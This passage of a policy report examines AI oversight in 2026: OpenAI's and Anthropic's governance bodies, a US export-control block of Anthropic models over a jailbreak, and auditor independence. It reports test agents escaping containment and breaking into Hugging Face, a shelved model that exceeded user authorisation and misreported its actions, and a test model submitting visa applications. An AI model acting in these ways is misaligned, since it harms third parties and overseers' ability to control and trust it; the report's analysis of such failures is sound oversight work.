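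The strongest evidence for Weissman's view is the overlap between the two boards. In an *OpenAI Report Card* for the agreement's first anniversary, critics counted 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sat on the company's board. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. The agreement required only two Foundation directors to stay off the company's board, and the Foundation reached that number in September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust.

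To remove the company's leadership, Christiano and Zico Kolter, the other separate director, would need four more votes for a majority of the 11. All four would have to come from directors who also sit on the company's board, and who would in effect be voting to overrule or dismiss themselves. The law gives these directors different duties in the two roles, and the memorandum requires annual training on the difference, but the company's own compliance chief helps provide that training.

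Shared directors have the advantage of knowing what the company is doing, whereas a completely separate board might learn of a problem months late. The report card's other criticism is therefore more serious than the overlap. Citing court documents, it lists business between OpenAI and companies in which OpenAI's leaders own shares, including a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. A director with such interests may be reluctant to slow the company down even if he believes in the mission.

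### The power to halt a release

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the most important safety power. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require changes, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The company and the Foundation also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

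Few outside regulators have as much power over a single model as the committee does. It can act without a court order, even on a risk nobody foresaw when the company wrote its thresholds. Kolter, who was chairman when the restructuring took effect, may attend all meetings of the company's board, and the company must give him the information its directors regularly get. The chairman cannot be a director of the company, so he never has to vote on its commercial plans.

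The committee is vulnerable because it belongs to the Foundation's board, and a majority of that board could narrow the committee's powers. Under the memorandum, the board would have to notify the attorney general in advance but would not need his agreement. Nine of the people voting would also be directors of the company whose releases the committee can stop.

A committee also needs people to do the work. According to the report card, Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that there was a limit to what a handful of part-time directors could realistically do. The memorandum addresses this by entitling the Foundation to reasonable use of the company's staff, models and research, free of charge. If the two disagree over what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board has the final say. Employees on loan could help the committee test a model, but they would still depend on the company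 for their careers.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch the following month. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

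It is unclear who decided to scrap Astra 6.1. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have ordered it, approved it or only heard about it afterwards. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls OpenAI's decision "seemingly unilateral". He credits the company for it but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

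Several academics took a similar view in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision and asked for a way to find out how the company had reached it. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

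The shelving shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety reasons. It is much weaker evidence that an internal body can make it do so. The company had its own reasons to hold back an agent that overstepped its limits and misreported its actions, because OpenAI agents had attacked another company's systems two months earlier and California was investigating. The committee's approval right would be tested only if managers wanted to release a model and the committee refused, since managers don't need permission to hold one back.

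The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's pauses in training. After the July attack, OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security. It delayed certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, after setting new requirements. Ten days before the restart, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which also disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack skills under the company's safety framework. Outsiders can see that somebody at OpenAI was willing to slow down, but they can't tell whether the next chief executive, or the same one under more pressure, would have to do the same.

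### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company over the July attack, in which about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack lasted around two and a half days.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It alleges that during testing, OpenAI deliberately left out or removed protections that it builds into its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

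No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. It said it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access further and adding monitoring, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports.

If the complaint is right, the power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack, because the agents ran on models that OpenAI had not released. The Safety and Security Committee's remit includes development, so it could have demanded better containment, but only if it had known about the problem. Its chairman is entitled to the information that the company's directors receive, which doesn't help if the company's monitoring missed the escape and the directors didn't know about it either.

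The attorney general ran into a similar difficulty. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but it told his investigators there had been more than 80. These counts don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all of them and of answering subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. Regular meetings under the memorandum had evidently not given Bonta's office the information it wanted.

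The financial penalties may not deter OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. A court could reach a much larger total by counting violations another way, such as by each misleading statement. California is also asking for the profits from the alleged violations and for court orders governing OpenAI's future conduct. The orders would matter most, since they could turn safeguards that the company now changes at will into legal duties.

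### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders, several of whom had left OpenAI, placed the power to appoint directors further outside the company. Anthropic describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it could elect grew in stages, and Anthropic said from the start that it would eventually be a majority of the board.

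Anthropic reported that Trust-appointed directors became a majority of its board in 2026, when the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined. The board previously had six members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who helped found the company; the investor Yasmin Razavi; the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings; and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft. If none of them had left by then, Narasimhan was the seventh member, and the Trust had appointed at least four of the seven.

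Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then the existing trustees have chosen new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment. Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Other appointees include Richard Fontaine, a national-security expert, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, was chairman when Fontaine joined, according to Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed.

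The Trust also advises Anthropic's board and managers, but it has no direct power to block a model's release. If the trustees thought a release was dangerous, they could urge the board to prevent it. If the board refused, they could start replacing the directors they had elected, but that might take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day. The Trust is therefore better suited to deciding what sort of people run Anthropic than to settling a dispute about a single release.

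A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the design proved faulty, and it raised the required majority as the Trust gained power, reasoning that the need for changes would shrink with experience. Critics have objected that outsiders couldn't judge how secure the Trust was because Anthropic's original announcement gave no percentages.

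How well the required percentage protects the Trust also depends on who holds the shares. Suppose an amendment needs 80% of the votes, and founders and early employees who support the Trust hold 25%. They can block any attempt to weaken it. If the company then issues new voting shares until their portion falls to 15%, outside investors could abolish the Trust without them under the same rules.

### Who could capture the Trust?

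The Trust has become a more attractive target for capture as it has gained the right to elect more directors. If the trustees decide by majority, three people can choose most of the board of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and through the board its chief executive. Someone would otherwise have to buy most of the voting shares to get the same control.

Trustees who own no shares in Anthropic don't profit when it releases a model early. But they also lose no money if they serve the company badly, so it is mainly their reputation and their belief in the mission that would keep them from accepting a tempting offer. An outsider who could secure a tenth of 1% of the value of a $300 billion company would gain $300 million, and could offer a trustee more than most people earn in a lifetime. Open bribery would be a crime and would probably be discovered, so a patient outsider would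 do better to get sympathetic people appointed as trustees.

Anthropic itself is in the best position to capture its Long-Term Benefit Trust, because it helps choose the trustees and supplies most of what they know about its models. If it steers the trustees away from candidates who seem difficult, the Trust could within a few years consist of honest people who share the managers' outlook, which would be a form of cultural capture. One-year terms would make it easy to quietly decline to reappoint a dissenter.

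A government would have other means of influence. Several of the Trust's appointees have made careers in law or national security, where relations with Washington matter. Liddell was also deputy White House chief of staff during Donald Trump's first term, as Anthropic noted when he joined the board. People with this experience understand political pressure and can help a company resist it, but they may also have friends in government they don't want to disappoint. A president who wanted to influence Anthropic would find it easier to approach people he or his staff already knew, though nothing in these appointments shows capture.

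Stockholders can amend the Trust, so they could take back control if a hostile group captured the trustees. No one could easily do that if the arrangement were permanent. But stockholders could also use this power against honest trustees who had delayed a profitable model. Requiring a supermajority makes both harder, and if Anthropic raised the threshold to protect good trustees, it would also protect bad ones.

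### Legal power and cooperation

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Body above the company's board | OpenAI Foundation's board | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Power over the company's directors | Appoints and can remove all of them | Elects and can remove a majority |
| Power over one model | A committee can halt its release | Advice only |
| Ties to the company | Nine of 11 directors also sit on its board | Trustees have no financial stake |
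| Who could weaken the arrangement | The Foundation's board, usually after notifying the attorney general | A supermajority of stockholders |
| Public official with a special role | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None |

OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper in most rows of this table. Its committee can stop a particular model, and two public officials have agreements they can enforce in court. Anthropic's main advantage is that the trustees who choose the directors don't run the company, so they aren't judging their own work when they decide whether the managers have gone wrong.

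Anthropic's design has a gap because it lacks an outside enforcer. An attorney general can sue on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, but the Trust is not a charity of that kind. According to Anthropic's 2023 account, the company and groups of long-standing stockholders had the right to enforce the trust agreement. Both might prefer a passive Trust. The Trust exists to benefit the public, but the public would have to rely on them to enforce the agreement.

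Neither design solves the problem that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. If Anthropic's trustees replaced the directors and the new board dismissed Dario Amodei, the trustees would keep all their legal powers, but the company's researchers could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and they would have plenty of job offers. Cloud providers could also hesitate to supply computers to a company whose staff were leaving, and investors could withhold the next round of money.

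Employees' threat to leave can also protect a company from a captured oversight body. If three trustees took orders from a rival or a minister and appointed an obedient chief executive, mass resignations might be the quickest way to defeat them. Employees can therefore use this power to defend whatever they believe in or profit from. At OpenAI in 2023, they held valuable shares and trusted Altman more than a board they hardly knew.

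A board or trust can prepare for the risk that employees will leave when it uses its power. It can get to know senior researchers before a crisis, have a successor to the chief executive ready and give its reasons quickly, with evidence. It can also use smaller powers first. Employees have less reason to leave when a committee delays one model for a month than when a board removes their chief executive over a weekend. But a delay works only if managers tell the committee what it needs to know and then obey, and neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's Trust has publicly overruled managers who were determined to go ahead.

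## What happened when the US government began to block AI models?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models, one of which had been on general release for less than a week. No board or trust had publicly made managers withdraw a model they wanted to keep selling. The government used export-control law. Congress had not created a regulator with the power to force a withdrawal, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models. Within weeks the government had also delayed the general release of an OpenAI model.

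### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government and Anthropic were already in conflict over military use of the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use them without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept "all lawful use" of Claude by 5:01 pm that Friday.

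Platformer reported that Hegseth's ultimatum came with two threats. The Pentagon might force Anthropic to comply by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for compelling factories to make munitions. Or it might designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label that usually applies to firms tied to hostile foreign powers. Platformer called the combination incoherent because the first threat implied that the military needed Claude, while the second implied that the military had to keep it out.

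The Pentagon carried out the second threat, effectively barring defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology. A day later, OpenAI signed its own contract to provide AI on the Pentagon's classified systems. The dispute over the designation went to two federal courts.

Any customer may refuse to buy from a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the designation also affected what other companies could buy. The government imposed this sanction as a customer, for reasons unrelated to whether a model was safe to release. When it did act on safety grounds four months later, it was acting against a company it had already punished.

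In April Anthropic revealed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extraordinarily good at finding software flaws that hackers can exploit. The company itself restricted access to the Mythos models for that reason. The administration had promised to stay out of the AI industry's way, but it now faced a security problem that the industry had described to it.

### The order of 2 June

*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House prepared an executive order in late May and invited leading AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical text on 2 June.

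The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Officials also had to create, by the same deadline, a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to anyone else, and could work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that would get it early.

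Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading that section as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. This limited only what officials could do under that section. Another clause left every government department's legal powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department kept its control over exports. Under a further clause, the order creates no right that a court could enforce, so a developer that had relied on the word "voluntary" could not sue under it when the government turned to compulsion.

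Observers disagreed about the order from the start. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* praised the classified tests as a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order had provided, but regretted that the review was not mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued when Trump signed the order that it would work as an involuntary approval system, whatever its wording. Both may have been right, because a government needs a way to measure dangerous capabilities before it can license models sensibly, but once it has one, it can also start refusing releases without admitting that it licenses them.

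### How an export rule became a block

Anthropic received a directive from the US government at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national in the world. Mythos 5 was more capable and available only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was a limited version that Anthropic had released to the public that week.

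The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely one as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods and technology, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. A law about exports became a power to block a model in the following steps:

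1. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce does this in an "is informed" letter, which it does not make public.
2. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sold chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those letters named particular customers. The letter to Anthropic covered all foreign nationals, a breadth that Just Security calls unprecedented.
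3. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The directive therefore reached foreign users on American soil and Anthropic's own foreign employees.
4. Anthropic switched both models off for everybody, Americans included, to be sure of complying. It presumably had no reliable way to check the nationality of each user.
5. From then on, Commerce could decide who got the models back and when.

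The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind, though most of the chain already existed. Only the breadth of the letter was really new, and one official could decide that without asking Congress, a court or the experts who test models for the government.

Without the directive or a legal explanation, outsiders also can't tell how the reported concern fits the law. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about hacking, but the power that Just Security describes concerns weapons of mass destruction. Commerce may have reasoned that a severe cyberattack could be equally destructive, or it may have relied on a different provision.

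### Which limits were missing

In June there was no public standard for deciding which models to block. The order's classified tests had been in development for at most ten days, and the government has not said whether it applied any threshold to Fable 5. Anthropic argued that recalling every model with a similar weakness would stop new releases across the industry.

The letter gave no specific reason either. Anthropic had to infer from conversations that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic says the government offered only verbal evidence. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond when the Associated Press asked for comment, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

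Anthropic also did not get a hearing. The two sides had evidently discussed the problem, since an official later complained about how the company had responded to the government's concerns. But in a private conversation, the only people judging the developer's answer are the officials who want to block its model. Nobody outside the dispute examined the evidence before millions of customers lost access.

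The directive also had no publicly announced end date. The order of 2 June capped early access at 30 days, but that limit was part of the voluntary framework and did not bind Commerce. The block was short. On 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations. Four days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to the company that it no longer needed a licence for either model (letter quoted in Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

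The block lasted eighteen days, which is a long time in this industry. If Fable 5 would have brought in $20 million a day, a figure invented for illustration, Anthropic would have lost $360 million in revenue, even if no customer moved to a competitor in the meantime. A competitor would have had good reason to want the government to send such a letter, and so would any politician who could take credit for lifting the block.

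A tip from another company may have prompted the block. Anthropic said that someone had shared one potential jailbreak with the government, and AllThings.How, a technology website, reported that the claim apparently came from a different firm. Nothing suggests that the claim was false or that the firm made it for commercial advantage. But an agency that can block a model based on a private tip, without showing the developer the evidence, has little protection against exaggerated tips.

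### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone, but on 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners and told the government who those partners were. It said the government had requested this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to release the models to everyone as quickly as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

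| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government intervened | After Fable 5 was on public release | Before general release |
| Form | Compulsory directive | Request |
| Who had access during the restriction | Nobody at first, then approved organisations for Mythos 5 | A small group of partners known to the government |
| Time until the government lifted it | 18 days | 12 days |

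Critics from several political camps concluded that the United States now licensed frontier models in practice. The fullest version of this argument is *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. It accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government had begun to decide which models needed review, who could use them early and when the public could have them, and had shown what might happen to a company that displeased it.

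Formally, OpenAI agreed to a request that no law required it to accept. It may also have seen advantages in cooperating. According to a Just Security article on the order, companies often accept voluntary regulation for self-interested reasons, and the arrangement may strengthen both the industry and the White House. A large developer with staff in Washington can negotiate a release date more easily than a small one, and it may gain government customers through early access for chosen partners.

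However, OpenAI objected to making this sort of government access the long-term norm, according to the intelligence firm Stratfor. OpenAI made the decision two weeks after the government had switched off a competitor's best models. Threats work this way in the model by Dal Bó and colleagues, where one punishment can make many later threats believable without anyone having to repeat them.

The clearest sign that a system is voluntary would be a developer that refused a government request without consequences. According to AllThings.How, the administration tried to stop Anthropic from releasing the model and failed. If that is right, Anthropic did refuse, and it lost the model within days. But AllThings.How is a secondary source, and Anthropic's own statement doesn't mention any such attempt and describes weeks of joint safety testing with the government before the launch.

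"Licensing" may be too generous a word for what happened, because a company that applies for a licence usually knows what it must prove, how long the decision will take and where it can appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the release. Axios's *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly described case-by-case interventions that shaped the industry without clear rules. Companies that dislike regulation may still prefer it to uncertainty. By the end of June, some in a technology industry that had bet heavily on Trump's hands-off approach were yearning for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

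### The framework nobody has published

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August, as the June order required, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had asked for information about the framework and went to court to enforce the request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Several senators also wrote to the administration with questions.

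In October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) adds that it was unclear whether participating developers could still share their models with other governments. That matters for bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' permission and had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

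Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its exact cyberattack tests, developers could train their models to pass them, and hostile governments would learn what American officials fear most. But the government could disclose which models need review, who decides and how long a decision may take, without helping attackers.

Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, offers two hypothetical scenarios. The administration could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the same status to the Democrats. Or it could hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president or his family had invested. He presents no evidence that either has happened, but the scenarios are a fair test of the framework's design because outsiders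 might not find out if officials did these things in secret.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, reached a similar conclusion. It called the government's initial intentions justifiable but worried that once officials can block a company's revenue, they can demand concessions, which might serve the public at first and later restrict free speech. The Center for American Progress cited an order Trump had already issued against "woke AI" as a reason to expect pressure over what models may say. A developer that received such a demand privately, while its finished model earned nothing, would have strong reasons to agree and keep quiet.

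### The September accord

Trump's next major step was public and much softer. On 29 September he signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee at each company to read the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies already did some of these things or had promised them before.

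The accord had no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text left open the possibility of turning the promises into law later. On the same day, Trump said he would never stifle the technology and promised that the government would not limit its development. Amodei, however, told reporters that how to address the technology's risks was still under discussion.

Outside experts were divided on the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation against the freedom to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce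 the risks.

The accord and the events of June left the United States with two unconnected kinds of AI oversight. The accord published companies' promises but set no penalty for breaking them. The government had also taken a model off the market, using a power that had no published rules. A company that broke a promise might face no consequences, or it might receive another letter.

### The SI Force

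On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". He did not say what powers the Super Intelligence (SI) Force would have (*Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, The News International, 2026).

Trump named all the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael, an under-secretary at the Pentagon. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

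The SI Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyberattacks, biological risks and control of AI models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules. The SI Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

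Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar events. Officials now learn of most incidents only if a developer chooses to tell them, and the system could fix that. But Michael's department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and is its opponent in court. Anthropic would have to report its worst failures to him, and it might reasonably fear how the department would use the reports. Developers with that fear tend to report late or vaguely, which leaves the government knowing less than it would if the reports went to a neutral office.

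The leaders of the SI Force warned companies that slow notification and poor corrective action "will not be tolerated", but did not say what the consequences would be. Before June, companies might have dismissed such a warning from a body with no defined powers, but the government's action at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday that month showed them what it can do.

By early December the SI Force mainly coordinated and negotiated. It had persuaded six companies to set dates for carrying out their promises under the accord, including hiring outside auditors. The promises remained voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Neither the charter nor the accord is known to let the SI Force block a model, but its members run or work for departments that have their own coercive powers.

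### The security case for the June directive

The administration's explanation came from an unnamed senior official, who claimed that Anthropic had been reckless in dealing with Fable 5's weaknesses and that this had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

The concern behind the charge was serious. Fable 5 was a restricted version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general use. If a jailbreak removed the restrictions, anyone with an account might get some of Mythos 5's ability to find flaws in software, so a bypass that would be trivial in a weaker model could matter a great deal in this one. Anthropic had also said at launch that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that defeats the safeguards very broadly. Officials could reasonably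 decide not to wait for that before acting.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak officials had described was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its faults. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that it had exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. American officials, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and none had found a universal bypass.

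Anthropic gave more detail than the government did, but it was the company that lost sales. It had also seen only what officials chose to show it, and they may have known of something worse. Officials may have lifted the controls because Anthropic repaired a real weakness in those 18 days, or because they concluded that the weakness had never justified a recall. In the quoted text of his letter, Lutnick gave no reason for lifting them.

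Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This position helps a company that has just had a model blocked, because it sounds more responsible than a demand to be left alone. But Anthropic had called for such a power before the directive, and a clear statutory process could also be used to stop its own future models.

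The Center for American Progress, which is outside the industry, took a similar position. It thought the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. One can think the government was right to worry about Fable 5 and still think that nobody should have been able to withdraw it by private letter.

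### Was it retaliation?

If officials withdrew the models to punish a company that had defied them, the directive was a case of political capture. Just Security noted that the earlier supply-chain designation had led some people to speculate that the government was deliberately targeting Anthropic.

The history gives that suspicion some basis. The government had used one unusual measure against Anthropic within the previous year and was still defending it in court when it used a second, in a way it never had before and without giving reasons. The directive covered only Anthropic's models, although Anthropic said a competitor's model could do the same things. Just Security could not see why the government had singled Anthropic out.

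There is also evidence against retaliation. The directive did not restrict the rest of Anthropic's business, including sales of Claude Opus 4.8. It ended after 18 days, while the dispute over military use was still in the courts in August. Officials who wanted to use the export controls as leverage in that dispute would have had more reason to keep them in place until Anthropic conceded. Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding, although it had reason to be polite because it needed the government to change its mind.

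The restrictions on GPT-5.6 may be the best evidence that Anthropic got no special treatment, but they don't settle the question. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote that the news about OpenAI answered whether the government was singling Anthropic out or starting a new policy for the whole industry. OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon, and the government limited its model anyway. But by then people had begun to accuse the administration of a vendetta, which gave officials a reason to treat the next company the same way, whatever their original motive. The government also made a request to OpenAI before its launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after its model was on sale. That difference may come only from timing, since the government can't ask a company to delay a model it has already released.

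The official's complaint about trust is hard to classify. A careful regulator should consider whether a developer takes warnings seriously, because no test can cover every danger. But officials may say they distrust a company when they merely dislike it. Nobody else can tell which is the case unless the officials cite particular warnings and how the company responded.

Carpenter and Moss's standard for industry capture can be adapted to this case. The public interest is the easiest part to establish, because the June order states the aim of deploying the best and most secure technology. Whether the directive departed from that aim depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was. Evidence that officials meant to harm Anthropic would have to come from their messages to one another before 12 June. The public has neither the technical report nor those messages, so retaliation remains a reasonable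 but unproven suspicion.

The events of June showed that one department could take a leading model off the market within hours, without public reasons or a neutral review. That power is open to abuse, because an official with the worst motives could have sent the same letter and Anthropic would still have had to obey it.

Since then, the government's model testers have moved closer to the White House. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently CAISI under a new name, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence. It means that if the government blocks another model, its political staff may have seen the evidence before anyone outside government, and could influence how the testers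 describe it. The request doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result.

The administration could still answer much of the suspicion about June. Both models are back on sale, so it has less reason to keep the directive and its evidence secret. It could publish them without any details that would help an attacker, and independent testers could then try the same jailbreak on Fable 5 and its competitors. If other models on sale in June gave the same help just as easily, the government would have to explain why it had withdrawn only Anthropic's.

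## Can private auditors and industry-funded bodies stay independent?

A president can dismiss the head of an agency or have its staff report to his office, but he has no such power over a private auditor. After June 2026, that became a strong argument for putting some AI oversight outside government. Private bodies can also match the salaries developers pay and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. But their most likely source of funding is the companies they check.

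In most audit markets, the company being audited chooses its auditor and can pick another one the next year. An auditor may therefore lose a client by reporting bad news and attract others by gaining a reputation for leniency. These incentives can make audit reports unreliable even if nobody offers a bribe.

### The Gujarat trial

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year randomised trial they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The trial measured how much damage this arrangement does and how much of that damage a different arrangement can repair.

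Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired a certified private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

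The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233, chosen at random, to a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
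4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Audits under the old system were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, which made the plants look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

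The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants they had not chosen and that could not dismiss them, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from recruiting more honest people. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less.

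Those plants had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the sample in the year before the trial. Accurate reports would probably have had much less effect if nobody had been able to act on them.

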